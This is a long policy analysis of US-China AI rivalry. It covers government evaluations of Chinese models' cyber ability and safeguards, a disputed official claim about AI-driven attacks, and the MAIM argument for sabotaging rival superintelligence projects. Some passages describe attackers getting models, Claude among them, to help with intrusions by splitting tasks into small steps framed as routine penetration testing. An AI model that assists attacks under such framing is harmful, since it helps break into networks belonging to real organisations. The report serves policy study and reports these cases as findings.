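V4 comes close to the American models on the first three tests, which are public, and falls well behind on the others. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so a developer is unlikely to have trained on the answers. CAISI also chose its overall set of tests before it saw the results. These facts make eight months the better estimate of V4's lag in general ability, although a buyer who wants help with school mathematics would notice almost no lag. V4's hacking score is less certain than its other scores because CAISI estimated it from a sample of the challenges.

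The latest published evaluation covers only cyber skills. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and CAISI last updated NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 12 August. On ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such work, scored 24 percent. But K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

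The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no defenders and a deliberately planted route through it, so the result suggests K3 could break into a small, badly protected business but is little evidence that it could break into a bank. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

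UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that two open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. CAISI's estimate for V4 was eight months across five subjects. These are probably the best public evidence on the size of the gap. Both compare only released models, and neither American nor Chinese laboratories release everything they have.

In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a comparison of open-weight and closed models that people sometimes cite for the same purpose. It groups American open-weight models such as gpt-oss with Chinese ones, and closed Chinese models with closed American ones. A much better open-weight model from an American company would therefore shrink the gap between open and closed models without changing how far behind China is.

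A lag in months also means different things to different people. For a government that wants to stay ahead of China's army, an eight-month lead may be comfortable or thin, depending on how quickly it can put new models to use. Bessent said in September that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. For a hospital's security staff, a lag of four to seven months is roughly how long they have to prepare before attackers can download capabilities that only a few American companies offer today.

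### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI works for a department whose job includes promoting American industry, and the department's secretary, Lutnick, introduced CAISI's first report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) led with that label. The wording reflects CAISI's assigned tasks, which include assessing "adversary AI systems". An office that starts from that label has some incentive to look for faults.

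CAISI's results since then have not all suited the department. In September 2025 it reported that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best model. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one test to check that it was running the model properly. British testers shared the work on K3. This record makes it hard to believe that CAISI invents its numbers, though it could still choose what to measure.

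A more serious problem is that CAISI compared Chinese models only with American ones, so its report cannot show whether the weak safeguards come from China, from releasing the weights, or from a young company spending little on safety. A French open-weight model would have been a useful control. Including gpt-oss, which is American and open-weight, helps somewhat, but it is one model from one of the richest developers. The cause matters for policy because, if it is open release, a rule against Chinese models will miss careless releases from other countries.

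The test of political claims has a similar gap, because CAISI looked only for the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. A Chinese tester could list claims favoured by the US government and would presumably find that American models repeat more of them than Chinese models do. CAISI can fairly answer that its task was to look for foreign influence on American users, and that it counted claims it judged inaccurate or misleading. But readers outside the United States still don't learn how often each country's models repeat the US government's narratives.

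PortBench is secret, which protects it from cheating but also keeps outsiders from checking it for flaws. K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than other models' ratings. In the cyber tests of K3, the institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. That was the right way to compare capability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on.

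### Bessent's claim about attacks

In November 2026 Bessent made claims about Chinese models that went beyond anything CAISI had measured. On 12 November he said that Iranians had used a Chinese model to disable refrigerators in French supermarkets, and that Chinese models "are dangerous because they don't have guardrails on", according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. On 20 November he told CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*.

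The best support for him is the FBI's warning on 13 November about ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to break into networks. Attackers had used it since at least August. ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to Claude and GPT as well as to DeepSeek, Kimi and others. On the copies that attackers controlled, the FBI found Chinese models "most prevalent", above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), is that the models are capable and cheap, and show no visible guardrails when the attacker describes the job as penetration testing, an authorised search for weaknesses. There are also scattered cases beyond ARTEX. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks hackers, lists malware from the Russian group APT28 that used Qwen, a model from the Chinese company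 Alibaba.

This evidence supports a narrower claim that attackers who use one popular tool mostly choose Chinese models. It's also unclear how many attacks this involves. Recorded Future counted 2,978 servers running ARTEX on 19 November, about double the number a month earlier, but IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) notes that these were servers, not confirmed attacks. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) says the same of an earlier count, and adds that Amazon's decoy systems caught ARTEX agents looking for credentials to commercial AI models.

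Taken literally, Bessent's claim is false. The Chinese group that Anthropic accused of spying on about thirty organisations used Claude. It broke the work into small steps and presented them as routine security testing, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). Much the same trick works on DeepSeek. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that an Iran-linked user had asked Claude to help recommend targets among US naval forces. A Yemeni group used it to develop targeting software for guided missiles, according to Ceder's *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* (2026). Much of this was preparation for attacks, and Anthropic did not say that any attack on a ship or base had followed, according to Mint's *Anthropic reveals Iranian operators used Claude to gather intel*. But another Iran-linked user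 had Claude disguise malware, which is harder to explain as research.

The public evidence doesn't show which AI model, if any, was used in the attacks on French refrigerators. France's cybersecurity agency blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, citing the hackers' digital infrastructure, a link to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). Iran rejected the accusation. According to Sabin's *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (2026), Recorded Future has followed an Iranian group and saw servers likely tied to it communicating with servers that host Claude. Recorded Future thinks the group is probably part of the same unit, but it has not confirmed any misuse of Claude or established whether AI played a role in the French attacks.

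AI could well have helped. The security company Claroty told Sabin that it had used AI to repeat six months of research on one of the affected brands of equipment in 28 minutes, for about six dollars. Bessent may also have seen intelligence that he could not publish. But he put the number of shops at 150, when the French agency had counted about 700, so he may have been speaking loosely. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a professor who correctly complained that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence.

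Nobody can yet count AI-based attacks by model, because the evidence covers some models better than others. Anthropic sees misuse of Claude in its own traffic and publishes reports about it, so Claude appears often in the public record. When an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private machine, no company sees the requests. Chinese models could therefore be used in a larger share of attacks than the published cases suggest, and that share may be rising as the models improve.

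Bessent's claim about guardrails has more support, given the 94 percent result in CAISI's first tests and the fact that K3 would readily attack a network. On 28 October, two weeks before Bessent spoke, China's Ministry of State Security also published a warning about the French attacks, advising operators to use strong passwords and keep industrial controls off the public internet.

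## How China judges American AI

When Chinese officials discuss American AI, they talk mostly about American power over China's supply of chips and about what Washington may have hidden in the chips it lets China buy. They rarely describe American models as dangerous in themselves. Beijing publishes much less of its reasoning than Washington does, so outsiders have to infer it from ministry briefings, state media and the work of scholars at Chinese universities. The scholars do not speak for the government, but they help shape the debate inside China, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

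### Containment and dependence

The day after Washington issued its November 2026 chip rule, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Because that phrase includes development as well as security, a measure that only slows China's economy also counts as an injury. American officials usually defend the controls by pointing to China's army, but pursuing the largest possible lead in chips, as Sullivan aimed to do, would hold back civilian progress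 too.

In Guancha.cn's interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, said the first Trump administration targeted particular companies, such as Huawei, while the Biden administration targeted the whole process by which China builds frontier AI. The second Trump administration, in her view, also wants the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards. All three treated China as the main rival in AI. Her account fits the growth of the controls since 2022 better than the decision to license exports of the H200 chip. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where Cai is deputy director, describes that decision as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and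 denying China a stable supply of advanced computing power.

China depends heavily on American technology. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If the forecast was right, Washington moved in a single week against sources that would have supplied almost 40 percent of that computing power. The rule had legal grounds, but it also confirmed to Chinese planners that relying on American technology is dangerous.

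### Suspected back doors

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called back-door security risks in the H20 chip. Two weeks earlier, the US government had promised to license sales of the chip to China again. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted advanced chips to report their location, and American experts who had said the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was ready. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no evidence of one when it announced the summons.

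The complaint treats several features as one, though a chip could have any of them separately. A location check shows roughly where the chip is, a kill switch lets someone turn it off, and a back door gives someone secret access, perhaps to the data. Even if a chip had only a location check, a buyer would find that hard to confirm. The suspicion also has some basis in American politics. Republicans and Democrats in Congress were still pressing for chip tracking in November 2026, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. If they succeed, the regulator will have been partly right about future chips, even if it was wrong about the H20.

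American licence terms for the H200 added to Chinese suspicion. The chips must pass through the United States for testing before they go to China, and the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reports that this requirement raised Chinese fears of tampering. The test reassures Washington about the chips' power, but it also means that a rival's laboratory handles them before the Chinese buyer does.

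*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts that China's national vulnerability database made a similar charge about a model, reporting what it described as a back door in Anthropic's Claude. Alibaba then forbade its staff to use the model. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. She gives no technical details, so her account doesn't show whether the flaw was deliberate, an ordinary bug or something else. The ban probably changed little in principle, because Anthropic already barred companies headquartered in China.

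### Buying fewer American chips

In the two months after the summons, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and then told some of the largest to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Washington began allowing sales of the stronger H200 in January 2026, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May. President Trump said the Chinese had not approved purchases "because they chose not to". The Fudan researchers replied that he was ignoring the American conditions, which included the tests and a payment to the US government.

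By May the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers, each for up to 75,000 H200s, or about 750,000 chips in all. Beijing partly relented in July. It planned to let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy some H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000, or roughly 27 percent of what Washington was prepared to license. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

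Few of these sales went through. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

Beijing's reluctance also helps Chinese chipmakers, which supplied more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. It is hard to say how much of the policy is about security and how much is about protecting local industry. If the danger is that a foreign supplier can cut China off, building up the domestic chip industry serves both aims.

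Some Chinese restrictions serve a different purpose, protecting the Communist Party's control of information. Rules in force since August 2023 make companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public keep out content that the authorities regard as subversive, and allow regulators to act against foreign services that break the rules. China's internet filters also block ChatGPT. The party would have reason to impose these measures even if American models were no better than Chinese ones.

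China also tries to keep its own AI companies from leaving. Chinese engineers founded Manus, which makes AI agents, and moved it to Singapore. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of the company complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. Washington's limits on American investment in Chinese AI reflect a similar worry about losing know-how.

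Beijing can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals. Manufacturers use gallium, germanium and antimony in products from chips to military equipment, and China produces most of the world's gallium. China banned exports of all three to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban after Trump and Xi struck a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in late 2025. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. The November rule threatened that bargain. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that China still extended its pause on the mineral controls on 24 November. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, but still had "many options".

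Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting the pause lapse, which would not have required it to announce anything new. Its restraint suggests that it expected to gain more from dealing with Trump directly, or that it was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Beijing did not necessarily think the rule harmless. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told The Business Times that export controls upset the Chinese more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan.

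### American military AI

Chinese scholars write about the American military's use of AI more openly than officials do. Qi Haotian discusses it in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Tsinghua centre. He worries most about nuclear weapons. A country deters a nuclear attack by keeping enough weapons safe to strike back, often by hiding or moving them. If AI helps the stronger side find those weapons, that side may be tempted to destroy them first. The weaker side, fearing this, may feel that it must use its weapons in a crisis or lose them. Qi doesn't say which country is the stronger side, but the United States has far more warheads than China.

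Qi acknowledges that China is also pursuing military AI. Xi Jinping has called for the "intelligentization" of the Chinese armed forces, which he wants largely modernised by 2035. Qi thinks the situation may be worse than an ordinary security dilemma, because each country hopes that AI will change the balance in its favour, not merely preserve what it has. He also credits the United States with some restraint, including a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them.

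### Why proposals for limits look like a trap

Sullivan, who dealt with Beijing on AI as national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". At the 2024 meeting in Geneva, Chinese delegates had treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan's remark is an American's account of Chinese thinking, but his own speech about the largest possible lead had given Beijing grounds for suspicion.

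Whether a limit on AI capability would keep China in second place depends on how the limit is designed. Suppose American capability stands at 10 and Chinese capability at 8. If both countries stop today, the gap of 2 lasts as long as the agreement does. If they instead agree never to go above 12, the United States reaches the limit first and China can catch up. The leader therefore does better under a freeze, while the follower does better under a common ceiling if it can get the chips it needs to reach it.

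In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown and for continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Under that combination, China could remain at 8 or 9 wherever the ceiling was. He argued that the slowdown would need China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute saw an obvious question for Beijing: if Washington wants help with safety while it restricts China's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

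On 14 September, Guo responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). He said all parties should work together on AI. He rejected the essay's approach to China, but in the words quoted he neither accepted nor refused a slowdown. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Trump gave China more reason for suspicion when he said the same weekend that "whoever wins AI, wins".

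American negotiators also fear that Beijing will plead that it is behind in AI to win concessions. Many in Washington think China did something similar when it joined the World Trade Organization. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, warned Washington to approach AI diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations".

Despite these suspicions, China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China could accept this commitment without giving up any chips or helping to preserve an American lead in AI models.

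### What China offers instead

China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative calls for rules based on "broad consensus" instead of rules from a small group of countries (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Xi made the case again in Shanghai in July 2026, in a speech titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*). China has also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

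This programme serves China's interests as well as its stated ideals. Most UN members are not American allies, and many want the cheap, downloadable models Chinese companies provide. Some people in Washington see the Shanghai organisation as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Western critics distrust Chinese AI much as Beijing distrusts American AI. In July a state television reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about The Economist's claim that China's open-source AI was itself a trap (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026).

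Beijing says it will also deal with Washington directly. In late September Guo called talks with the United States an "important pathway" for AI governance and said they should rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The same month, Xiao complained that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks, leaving the United States to shape much of it.

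Chinese scholars have been more specific. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, describes insecurity on both sides. The harder each country tries to make itself safe by getting ahead in AI, the less safe both may become, unless they share some guardrails. She sets three conditions for cooperation:

- It must be reciprocal. The two countries can exchange methods for testing models and reports of accidents, but China can't accept American test results as an international standard, or inspections that reach into model weights, training data or core engineering.
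- It must have boundaries. Governments can discuss cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command, but should not use AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.
- It must be open to other countries, including poorer ones, which should help to write the rules.

Cai's first condition would rule out treating CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek as binding on China. It would also make some agreements hard to check, because inspectors who can't examine the weights or the training data have to rely on other evidence. Her objection is reasonable when only one side inspects the other, but weaker if American laboratories must accept the same inspections. She doesn't say whether China would agree to mutual inspections.

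Xiao's conditions are more political. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they talk, to stop presenting every advance as a move in a contest, and to let scientists meet without fear of trouble over future travel. She suggests starting with named contacts in each government for AI emergencies, because a malfunction could look like an attack, and a government that distrusts the other may have little time to tell the difference.

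Washington ignored the first of these requests in November by issuing the chip rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The two leaders still agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Chinese leaders can evidently cooperate under worse conditions than Xiao recommends, at least on commitments that don't require scientists or inspectors.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

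Many American officials assume that China is racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything. Some speak instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across intellectual work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the claim of a race goes beyond the evidence. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) also disputes that there is a single race, arguing that the United States and China are pursuing leadership in AI in different ways.

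Chinese policy gives this view considerable support. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, notes in the Tsinghua collection that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He says the government has concentrated on networks of computing power and on getting AI into factories and public services. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes China's priority similarly. Sullivan, who had reason to look for signs that China was racing to build AGI, said Beijing was not as "AGI-pilled" as the United States.

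American private investment in AI was also about 23 times China's in 2025. That ratio overstates the difference, as Cai warns, because it leaves out Chinese state funds and public spending on infrastructure. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, noted in 2026 that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion.

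But Cai says directly that putting use first does not mean giving up the frontier, and Lu thinks China is building up, as part of its industrial policy, abilities that AGI would need. The chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, another leading Chinese laboratory, have discussed AGI in public. *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, agrees that the two countries have different aims but calls AI the "ultimate arena for great power competition".

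Remler offers a stronger reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh. He thinks China trails because it lacks computing power, not as part of a strategy. Leaders of Chinese laboratories have complained about the shortage, and some have said they may never catch up. If Remler is right, China may be emphasising applications because it lacks the chips to race, and it could change course once it has enough. China could also have a hidden programme. Sheehan says people in Washington wonder about an AGI project "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Such suspicions are hard to disprove, but he offers no evidence that a project exists.

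China discouraged purchases of the H200 for months, then planned to allow perhaps a quarter of what Washington had approved. A government that expected superintelligence soon, and believed the first country to reach it would win everything, would have bought every good chip it could get. Fear of back doors might explain some of China's caution, but the caution is still hard to reconcile with those beliefs. It fits a slower contest, in which China gives up some progress now so that it can later train models on chips nobody can withhold.

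American fears about the Chinese military rest on separate evidence. Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found that universities and research institutes, several with close links to defence work, were buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips. One of them, Northwestern Polytechnical University, researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the American blacklist since 2001. It bought two H200s in October for its management school and signed five contracts that year to rent computing power. The wider pattern supports the American claim that civilian sales can reach military researchers, although the management school's two chips are not a threat in themselves. The pattern is not evidence of a race to superintelligence, which would take many thousands of chips in one place.

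The Chinese government seems to be putting industrial use first while Chinese companies advance frontier AI as fast as their chips allow. Sheehan's comparison of company values and Remler's account of the chip shortage both describe China under American controls, so neither shows what Beijing would do with plenty of computing power. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers may eventually supply it. If Beijing then gathers the chips for one enormous training effort, that would support Remler's explanation. Continuing to spread them among factories and hospitals would support Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation instead.

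## The proposal to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that governments would sabotage a rival's AI projects if the rival came close to superintelligence. Three Americans wrote the paper: Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They think the fear of sabotage can keep any state from seeking a monopoly, and they call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a policy of sabotaging the other's AI projects.

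### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a rival's superintelligence could threaten a state's survival in two ways. The rival might lose control of it, which would put everyone in danger, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. They expect a state that faces either prospect to disable the project before it is finished.

A state would probably start by spying on the project to learn how far it had got, then interfere with it secretly, mostly by cyberattack. If that failed, the state might openly attack the data centres or their power supply, and some leaders might consider using missiles.

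By this reasoning, a rival's capability matters far more than its intent, regime or conduct. A rival cannot reassure other states by behaving well, because nobody could hold it to its promises once it had a superintelligence. Better control over the AI would not reassure them much either, since a superintelligence that obeys its owner is still dangerous to the owner's enemies. They would be reassured only if the rival did not build it alone.

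An outsider would find it hard to tell when a project had gone too far. The usual proposed warning sign is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up progress by doing the research that produces better AI systems. But laboratories hand over research to AI gradually, so there is no clear point at which a project becomes intolerable.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off between states that could each strike back after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why that stand-off can hold. A nuclear first strike is worth trying only if the prize exceeds

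V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage to the attacker if it fails, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 102. If the chance is one in ten, the prize must be worth at least 910. Well-hidden weapons keep π low, so both sides can safely wait.

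In the same model, a state that loses the race to AGI has no such protection, because the paper assumes that the winner dominates in every field and the loser cannot strike back. Waiting is therefore no longer safe, and MAIM calls for states to act before anyone has attacked them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls it a "hyperactive" form of mutual assured destruction because the danger of pre-emptive action is constant.

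### Three claims and two conclusions

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had already co-written a critique called *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later restated the argument for MAIM as three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

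1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects to prevent it.
3. If China does, the United States will back down and not risk a world war.

One possible conclusion is that threats or attacks will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Another is that people should want this, because the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly under the threat of sabotage. Someone can accept the prediction and still think the result would be a disaster.

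Delaney gives the claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives the chance that the descriptive conclusion holds.

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one analyst's judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points changes the result from 25 to 39 percent, and lowering each by ten changes it to 15 percent. Delaney also counts the claim about attacks as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If the threat alone were enough and China never had to attack, the claim would count as false, so 25 percent may understate the chance that fear of sabotage slows a race.

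### Would superintelligence be decisive?

China's expectation of losing its power depends on whether superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. People who expect such an advantage usually think automated research would turn a lead of months into a much larger one. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' projects and build weapons they could not match.

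The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that a state with AGI or superintelligence would still be vulnerable to a rival's nuclear weapons unless it could destroy them all in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence.

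A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could give a reliable probability of success. A perfect defence looks harder still, because an opponent can add decoys, use missiles that change course or deliver its weapons another way. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

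Fearon admits that an AI that could control people's minds would defeat his argument, though he finds the idea fanciful. A more practical limit of his argument is that it mainly concerns conquest. Delaney counts China as disempowered if its government falls or if it stops being a great power, and nuclear weapons protect its government much better than its great-power status. RAND describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI leads to wider use, more money to reinvest and then better AI again, until followers can hardly catch up. China could then lose most of its influence while keeping its government and territory.

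It is less clear that a nuclear power would start a war to avoid economic decline. The Soviet Union fell far behind the United States in the 1980s but did not attack it. Fearon's argument therefore weakens the case that superintelligence would threaten a nuclear state's survival, the kind of threat most likely to provoke an attack.

But he may not persuade leaders. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons has the same reason to attack as one that is right. This supports Hendrycks and his co-authors' prediction that states may resort to sabotage, but it also means they might do so because of a mistaken belief.

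Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Beijing's reluctance to buy American chips is consistent with that doubt and makes his 70 percent figure look somewhat high for now. He expects Chinese awareness to grow as AI improves.

### Would China attack, and would Washington give way?

A Chinese government that did expect to be at America's mercy would have a strong motive to act. Washington could try to reassure it beforehand, and *Demonstrating Restraint* considers several ways to do so, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that specifies how an American model should behave. Delaney doubts that any promise would bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage, because other states could no longer enforce the promise.

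He also gives reasons why China might hold back. It might fear retaliation, or hope to keep up by stealing American models. The United States could also expand its training runs in small steps, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Supporters of MAIM can answer that vague limits still deter. A Russian pilot does not know how far he can fly into NATO airspace before NATO shoots him down, but he is more careful than he would be if it never shot anyone down. However, a country can cross a vague limit without knowing it.

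States already carry out cyberattacks on each other, but missile strikes on a nuclear power's civilian data centres would be new. The taboo against attacking data centres may be weakening. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026) reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres and knocked some American military capabilities offline. Iran has no nuclear weapons, however, so the episode is weak evidence of how China and the United States would treat each other.

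Whether Washington would back down depends partly on whether the attacks worked. AI chips are concentrated in fairly few large sites, which makes them vulnerable. The United States could move them underground or spread training over many places, but that would take time and money, and China might catch up meanwhile. American voters probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. Delaney also thinks China would accept limits on its own AI in return, which would make a settlement easier to win support for.

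American leaders might see backing down as weakness or take China's threats for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little. Small initial attacks could show that China was serious, but they might also make Americans angrier and less willing to stop. Delaney's estimate of a 60 percent chance that the United States would acquiesce seems high if the attacks killed people on American soil.

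Whether anyone should want MAIM depends on values as well as predictions. Someone who thinks researchers cannot make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, but someone who thinks they can, or who fears nuclear war most, will not. Supporters of MAIM would advise building data centres far from cities and leaving their computer security weak enough for rivals to see inside, while opponents would advise hardening the data centres. Thieves, as well as foreign governments, could exploit weak security.

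### When an attack would pay

A government that is considering sabotage has to compare a certain cost with an uncertain benefit. Let p be the chance that the rival's project would bring a decisive advantage, q the chance that an attack stops it, L the loss the attacker would suffer from that advantage, and c the cost of attacking, including retaliation. The attack averts the loss only if the project really was decisive and the attack works, so its expected benefit is p × q × L. It pays when this exceeds c, or

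p > c / (qL)

Suppose the loss is 100, the cost is 10 and the attack has an even chance of working. The threshold is 10 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 20 percent. At that threshold, the attacker expects four out of five such projects not to be decisive, but it risks war over all five. If the loss stays at 100, changing the other two figures moves the threshold a great deal.

| Chance that the attack works | Threshold for p if the cost is 10 | Threshold for p if the cost is 30 |
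|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | Above 100%, so an attack never pays |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

There is no record of past superintelligence projects from which to estimate p, and no government has ever tried to stop one. Suppose intelligence officers put p between 10 and 40 percent, and military planners put q between 25 and 80 percent. At a cost of 10, the threshold ranges from 12.5 to 40 percent, which covers almost the whole range of estimates for p. Two advisers could therefore read the same reports and reach opposite conclusions about whether to attack.

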